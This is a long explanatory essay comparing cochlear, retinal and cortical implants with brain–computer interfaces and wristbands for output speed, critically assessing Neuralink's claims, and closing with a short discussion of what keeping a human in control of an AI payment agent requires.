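Sound makes a membrane vibrate inside the cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear. High notes shake it most near the entrance and low notes near the far end. About 3,500 hair cells along the membrane turn the movement into signals for the auditory nerve, so the brain can infer pitch from which cells are active. In most cases of severe deafness, the hair cells are destroyed but much of the nerve survives.

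A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands and continuously measures the loudness of each. The surgeon threads a strip of 12 to 22 electrodes into the cochlea, and each electrode emits pulses whose strength follows the loudness of one band. The high bands go to the electrodes near the entrance and the low bands to those further in. Current spreads through the fluid around the strip, so neighbouring electrodes excite many of the same nerve fibres and the user gets fewer separate channels than the strip has electrodes.

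The signal from a cochlear implant is crude, but it preserves the order of pitches along the cochlea and the rise and fall of loudness over time. Eagleman copied this arrangement in his vest, in which each of 32 motors represents a different frequency, and described it as transferring the cochlea to the torso. If the brain needed only a consistent signal, manufacturers could connect the frequency bands to the electrodes in random order, but none do.

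People who lost their hearing as adults often say that voices sound robotic or like beeps when an audiologist first switches the implant on. Their scores on speech tests usually rise fastest in the first three to six months and more slowly after that. Most can eventually follow conversation in a quiet room, and many can use a telephone. Audiologists adjust the settings during this period, but the electrodes stay the same, so much of the gain must come from the listener. The devices have also improved, and *Development of visual Neuroprostheses*, a 2018 review, attributes much of the recent success of cochlear implants to better signal processing and more channels.

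Adults who have been deaf from birth get much less from the same device. They usually become aware of sounds such as a knock or an alarm, and may lip-read more easily, but few learn to understand speech by hearing alone. Children born deaf who receive an implant in their first years often do learn spoken language. Since the hardware is the same, the difference must lie in the brain. Someone deafened at 50 can match the degraded signal to decades of experience of hearing speech. Adults who have never heard speech lack that experience, and their brains seem to have lost much of the ability to learn to understand it from scratch. Eagleman accepts that there is an early window for language, but the limit also applies to his best example.

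Speech in quiet is unusually easy to follow with a cochlear implant, because English is so predictable that a listener can fill in much of what is missing. Music is much harder. Suppose 22 electrodes divide the range from 200 to 8,000 hertz evenly by pitch. That range covers about 64 semitones, so each electrode covers about three, and neighbouring piano notes will often excite the same one. The timing of the pulses conveys some pitch, but not enough for most users to follow a melody well. Background noise is also a problem, because listeners separate two voices partly by fine differences in pitch, and an implant that blends both voices into the same few bands removes those differences. Many users have worn their implants for decades without learning to recover the lost differences, as the chain rule would predict.

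### Early retinal implants

Some diseases kill the eye's light-sensing cells but spare many of the nerve cells they signal to. The Argus II implant placed 60 electrodes on the inner surface of the retina, over the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. A camera mounted on glasses supplied the picture. The best acuity reported by He and colleagues is 20/1262, meaning that the user had to be 20 feet away to make out what a person with normal sight could make out at 1,262 feet. Users could locate objects, judge which way something was moving and recognise simple characters.

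*Reading Visual Braille with a Retinal Prosthesis*, published in 2012, reports that users of retinal implants at the time took tens of seconds to read a single letter and minutes to read a short word. At two minutes a word, the reader takes in about 0.04 bits per second, compared with about 20 for ordinary reading. The researchers suggested having software read a sign and show the user each letter as a pattern of braille dots instead of its printed shape. Braille suits a device with few electrodes because each letter needs only six dot positions, and some blind people already know it.

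Users learned to interpret what they saw. *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, a 2026 review, describes interviews in which people with the Argus II and a similar device, the IRIS II, compared their vision to "flickering lights" or the lights of the Eiffel Tower. With long training, and with help from memory, touch and hearing, they built a "lexicon of flashes". This supports Eagleman's view that people can attach meaning to an unfamiliar signal, although interpreting the flashes took conscious effort and was closer to knowing a vocabulary than to seeing.

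Part of the problem with the Argus II was that its electrodes excited the cells beneath them and also fibres that run across the retina from distant ganglion cells to the optic nerve. The brain interprets a signal from such a fibre as light at the distant cell, so patients saw flashes in the wrong places. Cochlear implants avoid this kind of scrambling because they preserve the order of the ear's pitch map.

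### The PRIMA trial

PRIMA, the chip under the retina that Hodak described to Eagleman, has 378 pixels that turn infrared light from the glasses into small currents. The currents excite the bipolar cells, which normally pass signals from the light-sensing cells to the ganglion cells. The rest of the retina can then do some of its usual processing, so the ganglion cells receive a more natural signal without software to imitate one.

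Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, tested the chip in 38 people with an average age of 79, at 17 clinics in five European countries. All had an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of vision but leaves the edges, and had vision of 20/320 or worse in the treated eye. After a year, 32 were available for testing. Three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable.

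| Result at 12 months | Number |
|---|---|
| Gained at least 10 letters on an eye chart | 26 of 32 |
| Average gain | 25.5 letters |
| Largest gain | 59 letters |
| Read letters, numbers or words at home | 27 of 32 |
| Reported medium to high satisfaction | 22 of 32 |
| Average acuity without zoom | 20/417 |
| Best acuity with zoom | 20/42 |

The eye chart has five letters to a line, so the average gain was about five lines. There was no comparison group, and Science Corporation, which makes the device, analysed the data. But without the glasses, participants saw no better than before surgery, so the gains came from the implant and not from general practice at reading charts.

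The average gain with the glasses grew from 16 letters at six months to 24.5 at 12 months. At six months, 20 of 35 people had improved by at least ten letters. Participants had training and could zoom in up to 12-fold, so they were probably learning both to interpret the signal and to operate the controls. Without zoom, their average acuity was almost exactly what the pixel spacing predicts, so learning brought them up to the chip's limit and they needed zoom to exceed it.

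Magnification narrows the patient's view. The 2-millimetre chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field, and improving acuity from 20/417 to 20/42 requires roughly tenfold zoom, which shrinks the view to about 0.7 degrees. That is about 5 millimetres of a page held 40 centimetres away, enough for two or three letters of newsprint. Faces are hard to see because the chip is only about 20 pixels across, so without zoom a face two metres away covers about 12 of them. TIME describes a patient who says the implant changed her life. She reads for an hour in the morning and an hour in the afternoon but still can't see faces or walk the streets unassisted.

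Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that retinal implants had been "altogether unsuccessful" and that every implanted patient remained legally blind. *Augmented reality powers a cognitive assistant for the blind* made much the same claim in 2018 about all devices that send raw images to the brain. In the United States, a person is legally blind if the better eye sees no better than 20/200 with an ordinary corrective lens, or has a visual field of 20 degrees or narrower. PRIMA's unmagnified 20/417 is much worse than 20/200. With electronic zoom, a patient who began at 20/320 and made the average gain would read the chart at about 20/100, but zoom is not an ordinary lens, and the trial reported acuity in the implanted eye, which need not be the better one. Many of these patients may therefore still be legally blind.

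Zheng and Meister's verdict of "altogether unsuccessful" no longer holds. They were writing about implants that stimulate ganglion cells, and did so before Holz and colleagues published their trial results. Most people in that trial could read again using a part of the eye that had been blind. It is unclear how much this improved their lives. A questionnaire about the effects of poor vision showed no change, though Holz and colleagues say it may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little.

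### Imitating the retina's code

PRIMA relies on the retina to produce the code. The other approach is to calculate the code in software and make the ganglion cells fire accordingly. Nirenberg and Pandarinath (2012), in *Retinal prosthetic strategy with the capacity to restore normal vision*, argued that the field had concentrated too much on adding resolution. They worked at Weill Cornell Medical College with mice whose retinas had degenerated. Their encoder calculated which spikes a healthy retina would send in response to an image. They introduced a light-sensitive protein, the transducer, into the ganglion cells so that flashes of light could make the cells fire in that pattern.

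HealthDay reported that the ganglion cells fired in patterns that matched those of normal retinas. The researchers could reconstruct images accurately from the encoder's output, and the mice followed a moving stimulus with their eyes. Adding the code improved the results far more than adding resolution did. But a reconstructed image shows how much information the spikes contain, not what the mouse saw, and an animal can follow a moving pattern without seeing it in detail. The researchers had applied for a patent on the system.

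NewYork-Presbyterian's *An Artificial Retina with the Capacity to Restore Normal Vision* (2012) announced that the pair had also worked out the code of the monkey retina, which it called essentially identical to a human one. They hoped to test a device for people quickly. Six years later, *Development of visual Neuroprostheses* said that the benefit still had to be proved in human trials. Bionic Sight, which Nirenberg founded, has since begun an early trial of a light-sensitive protein in blind patients. If a patient notices light after this treatment, the protein works, but researchers would have to compare the same patient's vision with and without the code to show that the code matters, as Hobbs and colleagues did for touch.

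There is indirect evidence that the brain doesn't learn to correct errors in an implant's signals. A healthy retina has ON cells, which respond when light increases, and OFF cells, which respond when it decreases. People with retinal implants see bright spots but not dark ones. To find out why, Carleton and Oesch (2026), in *Inhibitory Circuits Can Restore OFF Pathway Responses in Retinal Prostheses*, stimulated the retinas of mice with a degenerative eye disease as an implant would. They found that most types of OFF cell gave ON responses. If patients' retinas behave in the same way, cells that have always signalled darkness to the brain now respond to brightness. Patients' continued inability to see dark features suggests that their brains don't learn to reinterpret those cells.

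### Points of light from the visual cortex

A retinal implant can't help someone who has lost their eyes or optic nerves, so the electrodes have to go further along the visual pathway, such as in the visual cortex. Current there produces phosphenes, small flashes of light that seem to hang in space. In *The Next Frontier for Brain Implants Is Artificial Vision*, Mullin (2024) interviewed Bussard, who has several chips in his brain. He sees people and objects as white and iridescent dots, which he compared to "blips on a radar screen."

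In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021) describe implanting 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* (2026) reports that 88 of them produced phosphenes, and that she could distinguish flashes from electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart. After training she recognised letters including I, L, C, V and O, and located objects without error. The surgeons removed the array after six months, as planned, without complications. Six people have Cortigent's 60-electrode Orion implant. Users could find fist-sized targets and detect a moving bar, according to He and colleagues.

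Lighting up dots in the shape of a letter often fails because the dots blur together or don't join into a form. Physics World's *Dynamic stimulation of visual cortex lets blind people ‘see’ shapes* (2020) describes how researchers instead stimulated the electrodes in quick succession to trace the shape, which blind and sighted participants recognised. Designers can also fit the signal to the individual. A team led by Michael Beyeler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a deep-learning model to design stimulation for one blind participant with temporary electrodes, according to Eyesmart's *AI Helps 'Bionic Eye' Better Talk to the Brain, Study Finds* (2026). Both teams improved the result by changing the signal, without asking the patient to practise longer.

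Results from single patients can mislead. *The unexpected sight*, a 2026 case report, describes a man who had been completely blind for more than three years when researchers began stimulating his visual cortex. Some of his natural vision returned, and he could perceive light and motion and read large words. The stimulation may have helped, but one case can't rule out a recovery that would have happened anyway. If the researchers had tested only his performance with the device, they might have attributed what he saw naturally to phosphenes, the spots of light that stimulation produces.

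Adding electrodes to a visual-cortex implant won't necessarily sharpen what the patient sees. Ione Fine, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleague Geoffrey Boynton built a computer model of what patients would see and used it to simulate a film of a cat. The cat was clear with 45,000 pixels but blurred and barely recognisable with 45,000 electrodes in the visual cortex (University of Washington, 2024). Each cell in the visual cortex responds to particular features within a patch of the scene, and that patch overlaps with its neighbours' patches. Stimulating one cell therefore produces something larger and fuzzier than a dot.

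Fine says that a sharp image would require stimulating each cell with its own code, and that finding those codes would take years. Even at one minute per cell and two hours of testing a day, 44,000 cells would take a year. Her model assumes that the patient interprets the signal as an ordinary visual system would, so it can't show how much training might help. She says separately that there is "currently no evidence that people have massive abilities to adapt to an incorrect code."

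### The status of Blindsight

Blindsight is Neuralink's planned implant for the visual cortex. A camera would send images wirelessly to electrodes in the brain. Musk has said the first version's images would look like Atari graphics, but that later versions might surpass natural vision and show infrared or radar. He has also said Blindsight would let people born blind see for the first time.

Musk predicted that Neuralink would put its first visual implant in a person in 2025, and the company then moved the date to 2026. He said in January 2026, and again in October, that the implant was ready and waiting only for regulatory approval. On 3 December he wrote that the first one was "coming soon", but Neuralink had not reported implanting it in a person by then. Pplware's *Como Elon Musk quer devolver a visão aos cegos "em breve"* found no Neuralink study of vision in the US register of clinical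 trials. The company has released results only from monkeys. When engineers stimulated the visual areas of one monkey's brain, it looked towards an object that wasn't there.

The US Food and Drug Administration gave Blindsight a breakthrough designation in September 2024. The designation gives a company faster contact with the regulator and a quicker review. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) explains that the designation does not approve a device for implantation in people or for sale, or show whether the device works.

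Visual-cortex implants are least likely to give sight to people born blind. A researcher at Miguel Hernández University in Spain, where Fernández's team works, told Neuroscience News (*AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings "Two-Way" Artificial Vision Closer to Reality*) that the visual cortex of such people never fully develops the ability to see, so an implant has "no pre-existing code to communicate with." Adults born deaf tend to get limited benefit from cochlear implants received this late, even though those implants are better than visual-cortex implants.

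### Why patients are a poor guide to healthy users

A crude signal can be enough when the person needs only a little information, as in recognizing a knock at the door, or already knows most of what to expect, as when a late-deafened listener guesses much of a sentence. The device also has to keep the sense's natural map roughly in order, as the cochlear implant does. The signal has to be more precise when the meaning depends on fine differences between many cells at once, as it does in a melody, a face or a page of print. Practice helps in all these cases, but so far it has not supplied detail that the device left out.

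A healthy adult who wants a radar sense has no memory of radar that a crude signal could revive, and in that respect is more like an adult born deaf than one deafened at 50. An engineer could avoid this problem by converting the radar signal into an ordinary picture, which the visual system can already interpret. But the eyes can also receive that picture, as they do with infrared goggles, and at much better resolution than any cortical implant has offered.

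The patients' gains are also measured from a very low baseline. A dozen phosphenes help a person who sees only darkness, but a sighted person would have to pick them out from a full visual scene. In the PRIMA trial, four of the 32 people tested relied on their natural vision when Holz and colleagues let them choose, even though the treated eye had started at 20/320 or worse. Of the 38 people who had the operation, 19 suffered at least one serious adverse event, such as raised pressure in the eye or a hole in the retina, though most of these cleared up within two months. Someone who can no longer read may reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy volunteer would be taking it for a signal much worse than their own eyesight.

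## Measured output speed of brain implants and wearables

Musk sees output as the bottleneck, and implants and wearables compete directly on it. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in people who can no longer speak or move, placing them in the motor cortex, the brain region that sends commands to the muscles. Meta sells a wristband that picks up the same kind of command once it reaches the forearm. For a healthy person, the speeds to beat are about 13 bits per second for speech and about 4 for typing.

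### From voltages to words

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a speech decoder that one man used at home for nearly two years. Casey Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and few people can understand his speech. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that moves the mouth and tongue. When he tries to say a sentence, the software works in four steps:

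1. It reads the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Every 20 milliseconds it counts the spikes and measures the strength of the signal.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent readings into a probability for each of the 39 sounds of English, or for silence.
3. A language model looks for the likeliest words, from a vocabulary of 125,000, and puts them on a screen as he goes.
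4. When he stops, a larger language model compares the candidate sentences and picks the final text.

The language model does a lot of the work. The software in effect multiplies two quantities:

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

Suppose Harrell tries to say "I paid the bill". The sounds "b" and "p" need similar movements, and the brain signal favours "pill" by 0.6 to 0.4. But after "I paid the", English speakers say "bill" perhaps 50 times as often as "pill". Multiplying 0.4 by 50 gives "bill" a score of 20 against 0.6 for "pill", so the software chooses "bill" with 97% confidence. The same mechanism can produce fluent nonsense when the brain signal is weak. One sentence that Harrell rated as mostly correct came out as "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

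Most speech decoders work in stages like these. Zhang and eleven colleagues (2025) instead trained a single network to turn neural activity into sentences, so that training can adjust every stage at once.

The electrodes deliver about 7.7 million readings per second, while the decoded words carry about 5 bits per second. This fits Angle's point that recovering a slow decision can require recording at a high rate.

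### Speech implants since 2021

According to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024), the first decoder to work for someone with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words. Two much faster systems followed in 2023. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* reports that speed for the Stanford system, used by a woman with ALS. A review, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, gives the system's word error rate as 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with 125,000 words. A San Francisco group's system reached 78 words a minute with a woman paralysed by a stroke, but it had a 1,024-word vocabulary and got a quarter of the words wrong.

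If errors fall independently, a ten-word sentence has about a 7% chance of being entirely correct at a word error rate of 23.8%, and a 78% chance at 2.5%. *A Lost Voice Regained* reports that Harrell's implant reached the 2.5% rate with the full vocabulary, at 31.6 words a minute, during his first months with it in 2023 and 2024. That was half the Stanford speed, but accurate enough for a listener to rely on.

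Harrell then spoke prompted sentences in two ways. When he voiced the words, he reached 30.6 words a minute with more than 99% accuracy. When he mouthed them silently, he reached 49.7 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. In his own conversations, where he mostly preferred the silent method because it tired him less, he averaged 56 words a minute. Nobody can compute a word error rate for those conversations, because only Harrell knows what he meant to say. He marked 53% of 183,060 sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and called 26% mostly correct.

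Words appear on the screen about a fifth of a second after he tries to say them. The final version of a sentence appears a median of 1.8 seconds after he stops, and more than five seconds after for sentences of 20 words or longer. In 2025 the same group at the University of California, Davis, turned his brain activity directly into sound instead of text, with a delay of about a fortieth of a second. He could change his intonation, but without a language model to fill the gaps, listeners understood only about 60% of the words.

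Harrell's use of the system also fits Musk's claim that people average less than one bit per second over a day. He produced 1,960,163 words in 444 days. At about 5 bits a word, that is 22,000 bits a day, or 0.26 bits per second over 24 hours. At his average pace, those words took about 580 of the 3,800 hours the system was switched on. A decoder twice as fast would have made his conversations easier, but he wasn't trying to say anything for most of that time.

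Neuralink began its speech trial, VOICE, with a man with ALS who received an implant in January 2026. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* reported that the system took a few seconds to turn his signals into speech and still made mistakes. By November, Neuralink claimed 75 words a minute. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) points out that this claim has no scientific or regulatory certification, while other groups publish in peer-reviewed journals. Without an error rate and vocabulary size, nobody can tell whether this result is better than the 78 words a minute reported in 2023.

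Between 2023 and 2026, then, speech implants became far more accurate and reliable but hardly any faster.

### Typing with attempted finger movements

Decoders can also read attempted hand movements. In a trial by BrainGate, a consortium of American universities and hospitals, two people with paralysis typed on an on-screen standard keyboard by attempting finger movements. Each key corresponded to one finger and one of three movements (extending, pressing down or curling), giving 30 combinations. A neural network predicted the key from motor cortex activity, and a language model corrected the output. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives the better participant's top speed as 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. He needed only 30 sentences to calibrate the system. The other participant,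 who has ALS, reached 47 characters a minute, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* adds that the faster participant can still speak, so he could dictate several times as fast as he types. An earlier BrainGate implant that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute. Neuralink reports 40 words a minute from a participant who imagines moving his fingers, and aims for 140, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Even 140 words a minute is slower than conversation.

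### Reading the muscles and the scalp

When someone moves a finger, a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, and the muscle fibres it controls in the forearm produce a voltage that electrodes on the skin can detect. One nerve cell controls many fibres, so the muscle amplifies the nerve's signal. Meta's wristband uses this amplified signal.

Researchers at Meta's Reality Labs described the wristband in *Nature* in 2025. They trained its decoders on recordings from thousands of people, and new users could use it without calibrating it first, whereas the cortical implants described above all needed data from their own user. The band read letters that participants wrote with a finger, as if holding a pen, at a median of 20.9 words a minute. In other tests, it detected 0.88 discrete gestures a second, such as pinches and swipes, and participants reached 0.66 targets a second by turning the wrist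 to move a cursor. Training the handwriting decoder further on an individual's data improved it by 16%. Meta started selling a version with its display glasses in September 2025 and announced in January 2026 that some users would be able to write messages by hand movement.

People can type with a wristband sold in shops almost exactly as fast as with the BrainGate implant. The comparison is not quite fair, because the implant's users cannot move their hands, but it shows that a healthy person would gain little from typing through the cortex with the best published system.

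Recording from the scalp is safe but slower. The usual systems show a grid of letters that flicker at different rates, and the electrical activity of the visual cortex reveals which letter the user is looking at. These spellers suit only people who can still control their eyes. The best-known result, from 2015, was up to 60 characters (12 words) a minute. According to He and colleagues, scalp-based language systems are limited in both speed and practicality. In 2025 another Meta group decoded sentences while healthy volunteers typed them on a keyboard. The group got 32% of characters wrong when it recorded the brain's magnetic field with a scanner the size of a small room, and 67% wrong with scalp electrodes.

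The table converts each text rate to bits a second by dividing words a minute by 12, the rule given earlier. The rule ignores errors, so it overstates the output speed of systems that make many of them.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits per second | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp speller, 2015 | up to 12 | 1.0 | not comparable |
| Handwriting implant | 18 | 1.5 | not comparable |
| Meta wristband, handwriting | 20.9 | 1.7 | not comparable |
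| Typing implant, better participant, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| Speech implant, ALS, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| Same man, voiced, prompted, 2026 | 30.6 | 2.6 | under 1% |
| Same man, silent, prompted, 2026 | 49.7 | 4.1 | 3.5% |
| Same man, own conversation, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 | unknown |
| Neuralink finger typing, company figure | 40 | 3.3 | none found |
| Speech implant, ALS, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 | 23.8% |
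| Neuralink speech, company figure, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 | none found |
| Speech implant, stroke, 2023 (1,024 words) | 78 | 6.5 | 25% |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | 3.0 | – |
| Keyboard typing, average | 51 | 4.3 | – |
| Conversation | 160 | 13.3 | – |

The smartphone and conversation figures come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Dictation can get close to conversational speed, though corrections slow it down. In a 2016 study from Stanford and Baidu, people entered short messages on a phone about three times as fast by voice as with the keyboard.

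### How researchers score a cursor

Paralysed people need a mouse as much as they need words, and researchers measure cursor control in bits per second too, but they don't count those bits in the same way. In the usual test, a grid of squares fills the screen, one square lights up, and the user moves the cursor there and clicks. The score is:

B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) ÷ t

N is the number of squares, C the number of correct clicks, E the number of wrong clicks and t the time in seconds. The score is zero if wrong clicks outnumber correct ones. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard with one "delete" key, which leaves N − 1 keys to type with, and each mistake takes one more click to undo.

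On a 30 by 30 grid of 900 squares, each net correct selection counts as log₂ 899, or 9.81 bits. Someone who selects 73 correct squares and 4 wrong ones in a minute makes 69 net correct selections, or 1.15 a second, and scores 11.3 bits per second.

The cursor score is slightly higher than the expert typist's 10 bits per second, but it is calculated as if all 900 squares were equally likely, while some English letters are more common than others. At the same 1.15 clicks a second, the same person would type 14 words a minute on a screen keyboard, or about 1.2 bits per second of text. Larger keys would be quicker to hit, but doubling the speed would still produce only 28 words a minute.

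In the test, the computer chooses a square and lights it up, so the user doesn't have to decide anything. The score measures how well the link can transmit a choice, but people outside the laboratory don't choose among 900 equally likely options every second.

Scores also depend on the grid. On a grid of 196 small squares, Harrell's neural cursor scored 2.90 bits per second and an eye tracker scored 0.80. On a grid of 36 larger squares, the eye tracker scored 2.59 and the neural cursor 1.67. He used the eye tracker for the large buttons of his speech system and the neural cursor on his computer.

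### Neuralink's cursor record

In 2017 a Stanford study with three patients reported cursor control scores of 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from a spinal cord injury, scored 4.6 bits per second in his first research session in 2024 and soon reached 8.0. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that its own engineers score about 10 with a mouse.

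The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink announced a new record in a blog post on 1 October 2026. According to CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), six participants set personal records, three of them beat the company's previous best of 10.39 bits per second, and one, known as P15, reached 11.32. Neuralink says this is better than most able-bodied people can do.

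All of these figures come from companies, and no outside group has checked them. CHIP warns that laboratories use different tasks, so scores from different groups can't be compared directly. Neuralink also compares one person's best score with other people's typical scores. Its result of 11.32 bits per second is 13% to 42% higher than its earlier figure of 8 to 10 for able-bodied mouse users, who would probably also improve if they practised the grid for as long as P15. It's still plausible that the best implant users, who cannot move their hands, now control a cursor about as well as able-bodied people.

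Neuralink's training method may matter more than its speed record. A decoder normally learns from labelled data, so the user has to move the cursor to known targets. Neuralink's participants had produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings, mostly without labels. The company trained a network to find recurring patterns in them, much as developers train language models on unlabelled text, and built cursor decoders on top of it. For some participants, calibration fell from about 10 minutes a day to 10 minutes a week. In one experiment, a participant used a decoder that engineers had calibrated about 20 months earlier. The company also moved a model from one participant to another, keeping 99% of its weights fixed, and it still outperformed the second person's usual decoder. If that holds up, implants could begin to work for new users with little training, as the wristband does.

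Neuralink's new cursor can also jump straight to the object the software guesses the user wants.

The results are much less encouraging for Musk's larger claim. In August 2024 he said that Neuralink would exceed the world record by orders of magnitude in the years to come, and mentioned a figure of 100. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives Arbaugh's best by July 2024 as 9.51 bits per second. Two years later, after much more data had been collected, the record was 19% higher. Scores have levelled off near those of a person using a mouse, as one would expect if the limit is now the person's own speed at seeing a target and choosing to click on it.

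Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second in sheep, about ten to twenty times what it says Neuralink and BrainGate have shown. It played sequences of tones to the sheep and worked out which tones they had heard from activity in the auditory cortex. In Jiang's terms, that is decodable neural information. The sheep weren't choosing the tones or trying to communicate, so the figure shows that the hardware can record a lot but doesn't measure how quickly a person can express a thought.

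### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, promises an alternative to slow wearables and risky surgery. It launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million, including money from OpenAI, and described its long-term mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. It plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive signals with methods that reach deep into tissue, such as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue.

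The molecular part probably builds on work by one of its founders, Mikhail Shapiro of the California Institute of Technology. His laboratory takes microbial genes for gas-filled protein shells and puts those genes into other cells. The shells reflect ultrasound, so a scanner can detect what the cells are doing. To use this in a human brain, doctors would have to deliver these genes to neurons and show that this is safe.

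An ultrasound interface that avoids implants in brain tissue may still require surgery, because skull bone absorbs and distorts ultrasound. The clearest demonstration in a person used a man who had already lost part of his skull and had the gap covered with a plate that lets ultrasound through. In 2024 a team that included Sumner Norman, another of Merge's founders, scanned his brain through the plate and could tell when he was playing a video game or a guitar. This kind of ultrasound detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. The result is far from producing text, and Merge's announcement contained no results in people. The company may find a way to get ultrasound through intact bone, but for now the table leaves out its approach.

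### Surgery, drift and removal

Opening the skull risks bleeding and infection. The best long-term safety record is BrainGate's, which Rubin and colleagues published in *Neurology* in 2023. It covers 14 people with implants over a total of 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They had 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. The device caused no deaths, lasting harm or infections inside the skull. This is reassuring, but 14 people are too few to rule out rare, severe complications. A complication that none of them suffered could still have a true rate as high as 19%. BrainGate's wires also pass through the skin to a socket on the skull, which leaves a wound that needs care and keeps the user connected to a trolley of computers. Harrell's carers need about 20 minutes a day to connect him.

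Neuralink's implant is wireless and sits under the skin. The first British patient went home the day after his operation in October 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh's operation also went well, but within weeks many of the fine threads that carry the electrodes had slipped out of his brain. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports that about 870 of 1,024 electrodes had stopped working. His score fell to about 2 bits per second, then rose past its old level after engineers rewrote the software. He reached the 9.51 bits per second that ElonX records with roughly 15% of the electrodes. Cursor control needed far fewer electrodes than the device provides, though a speech decoder might not have recovered so well.

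When Arbaugh asked whether the company could remove, repair or replace the implant, its doctors said they would rather avoid another brain operation and gather more information. The company changed its procedure for later patients, but only 39% of the second participant's electrodes were working in August 2024. Upgrading an implant also requires another operation, whereas people can replace a phone every few years and take off a wristband at night.

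The signal also drifts. Electrodes shift slightly and firing patterns change from day to day, so a decoder loses accuracy over time. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* adds that speech signals vary with the user's fatigue, attention and way of imagining the words. Software has reduced this problem considerably. Harrell's decoder, for example, retrains itself as he talks. More than 90% of his electrodes still picked up spikes 19 months after surgery. Paradromics (2026) says recordings from two sheep have stayed stable for more than four years, though this is also a company claim.

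### For people who cannot speak or move

Before his implant, Harrell could communicate at 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter, or 6.3 with a mouse that followed his head. With the implant he talks at 56 words a minute, about eight times as fast, and Card and colleagues report that he has kept a full-time job. No wearable offers him a similar speed. Someone in his position has good reason to accept the surgery, and that reason gets stronger as the devices become more reliable.

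People who are paralysed but can speak, such as Arbaugh, have little reason to write with an implant, because dictation is faster. An implant does give them a cursor they can use lying down, without a carer to put a stick in their mouth. Harrell's scores suggest that eye trackers and voice commands work better than implants for selecting large buttons, but worse for small ones. Some people with spinal injuries still produce faint signals in their forearm muscles, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are working with Meta to test whether the wristband can read them.

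### For people who can

Healthy people can talk at about 160 words a minute, which is about three times as fast as Harrell's implant and twice as fast as any implant in the table, including those that get a quarter of the words wrong. In a quiet office, where talking is awkward, a keyboard matches the speed of the best accurate implant at no risk. A wristband is handy for quick replies, though slower than a phone.

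On 30 October 2026, Musk wrote that output bandwidth "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Existing systems give little reason to believe this, because they read the commands for moving the mouth or fingers, which run at roughly the pace of the movements. Harrell sped up when he stopped using his voice, so the body accounts for part of the limit, and decoding imagined speech may bring some further gain. But to go far beyond the speed of talking, a device would have to read a faster inner stream of plans. Jiang treats this stream as an open question, and no one has shown that it exists.

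Neuralink's own demonstration suggests another reason people might not need the speed. In October its engineers let a VOICE participant think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which a Grok agent, built on xAI's model, carried out on his computer. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one person has tried it and that the company has published no figures for its speed or accuracy. A ten-word request carries only about 50 bits, and anyone who can talk can give the same order to the same agent in four seconds, though Neuralink presents the demonstration as a preview of what a faster link could do.

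## Arguments that a faster interface would keep people in control of AI

Someone who gives an AI agent an order does not necessarily control what it does next. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and is about to send £50,000 to a regular supplier, but a fraudster changed the supplier's bank details the day before. The finance manager is in the loop on this payment only if four conditions hold:

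1. She gets the relevant information: the agent tells her that the bank details have changed.
2. She gets it in time, before the money leaves.
3. She understands it, and recognises the sudden change as a sign of fraud.
4. She can change the outcome, because the payment stops if she refuses it.

A faster interface between the manager and the agent mainly saves time. The fact she needs is one line long, so any screen can show it. The hard part is picking that line out of thousands, which is the agent's job. She learned to recognise fraud from experience, and the permissions the company gave the agent determine whether her refusal stops the payment.

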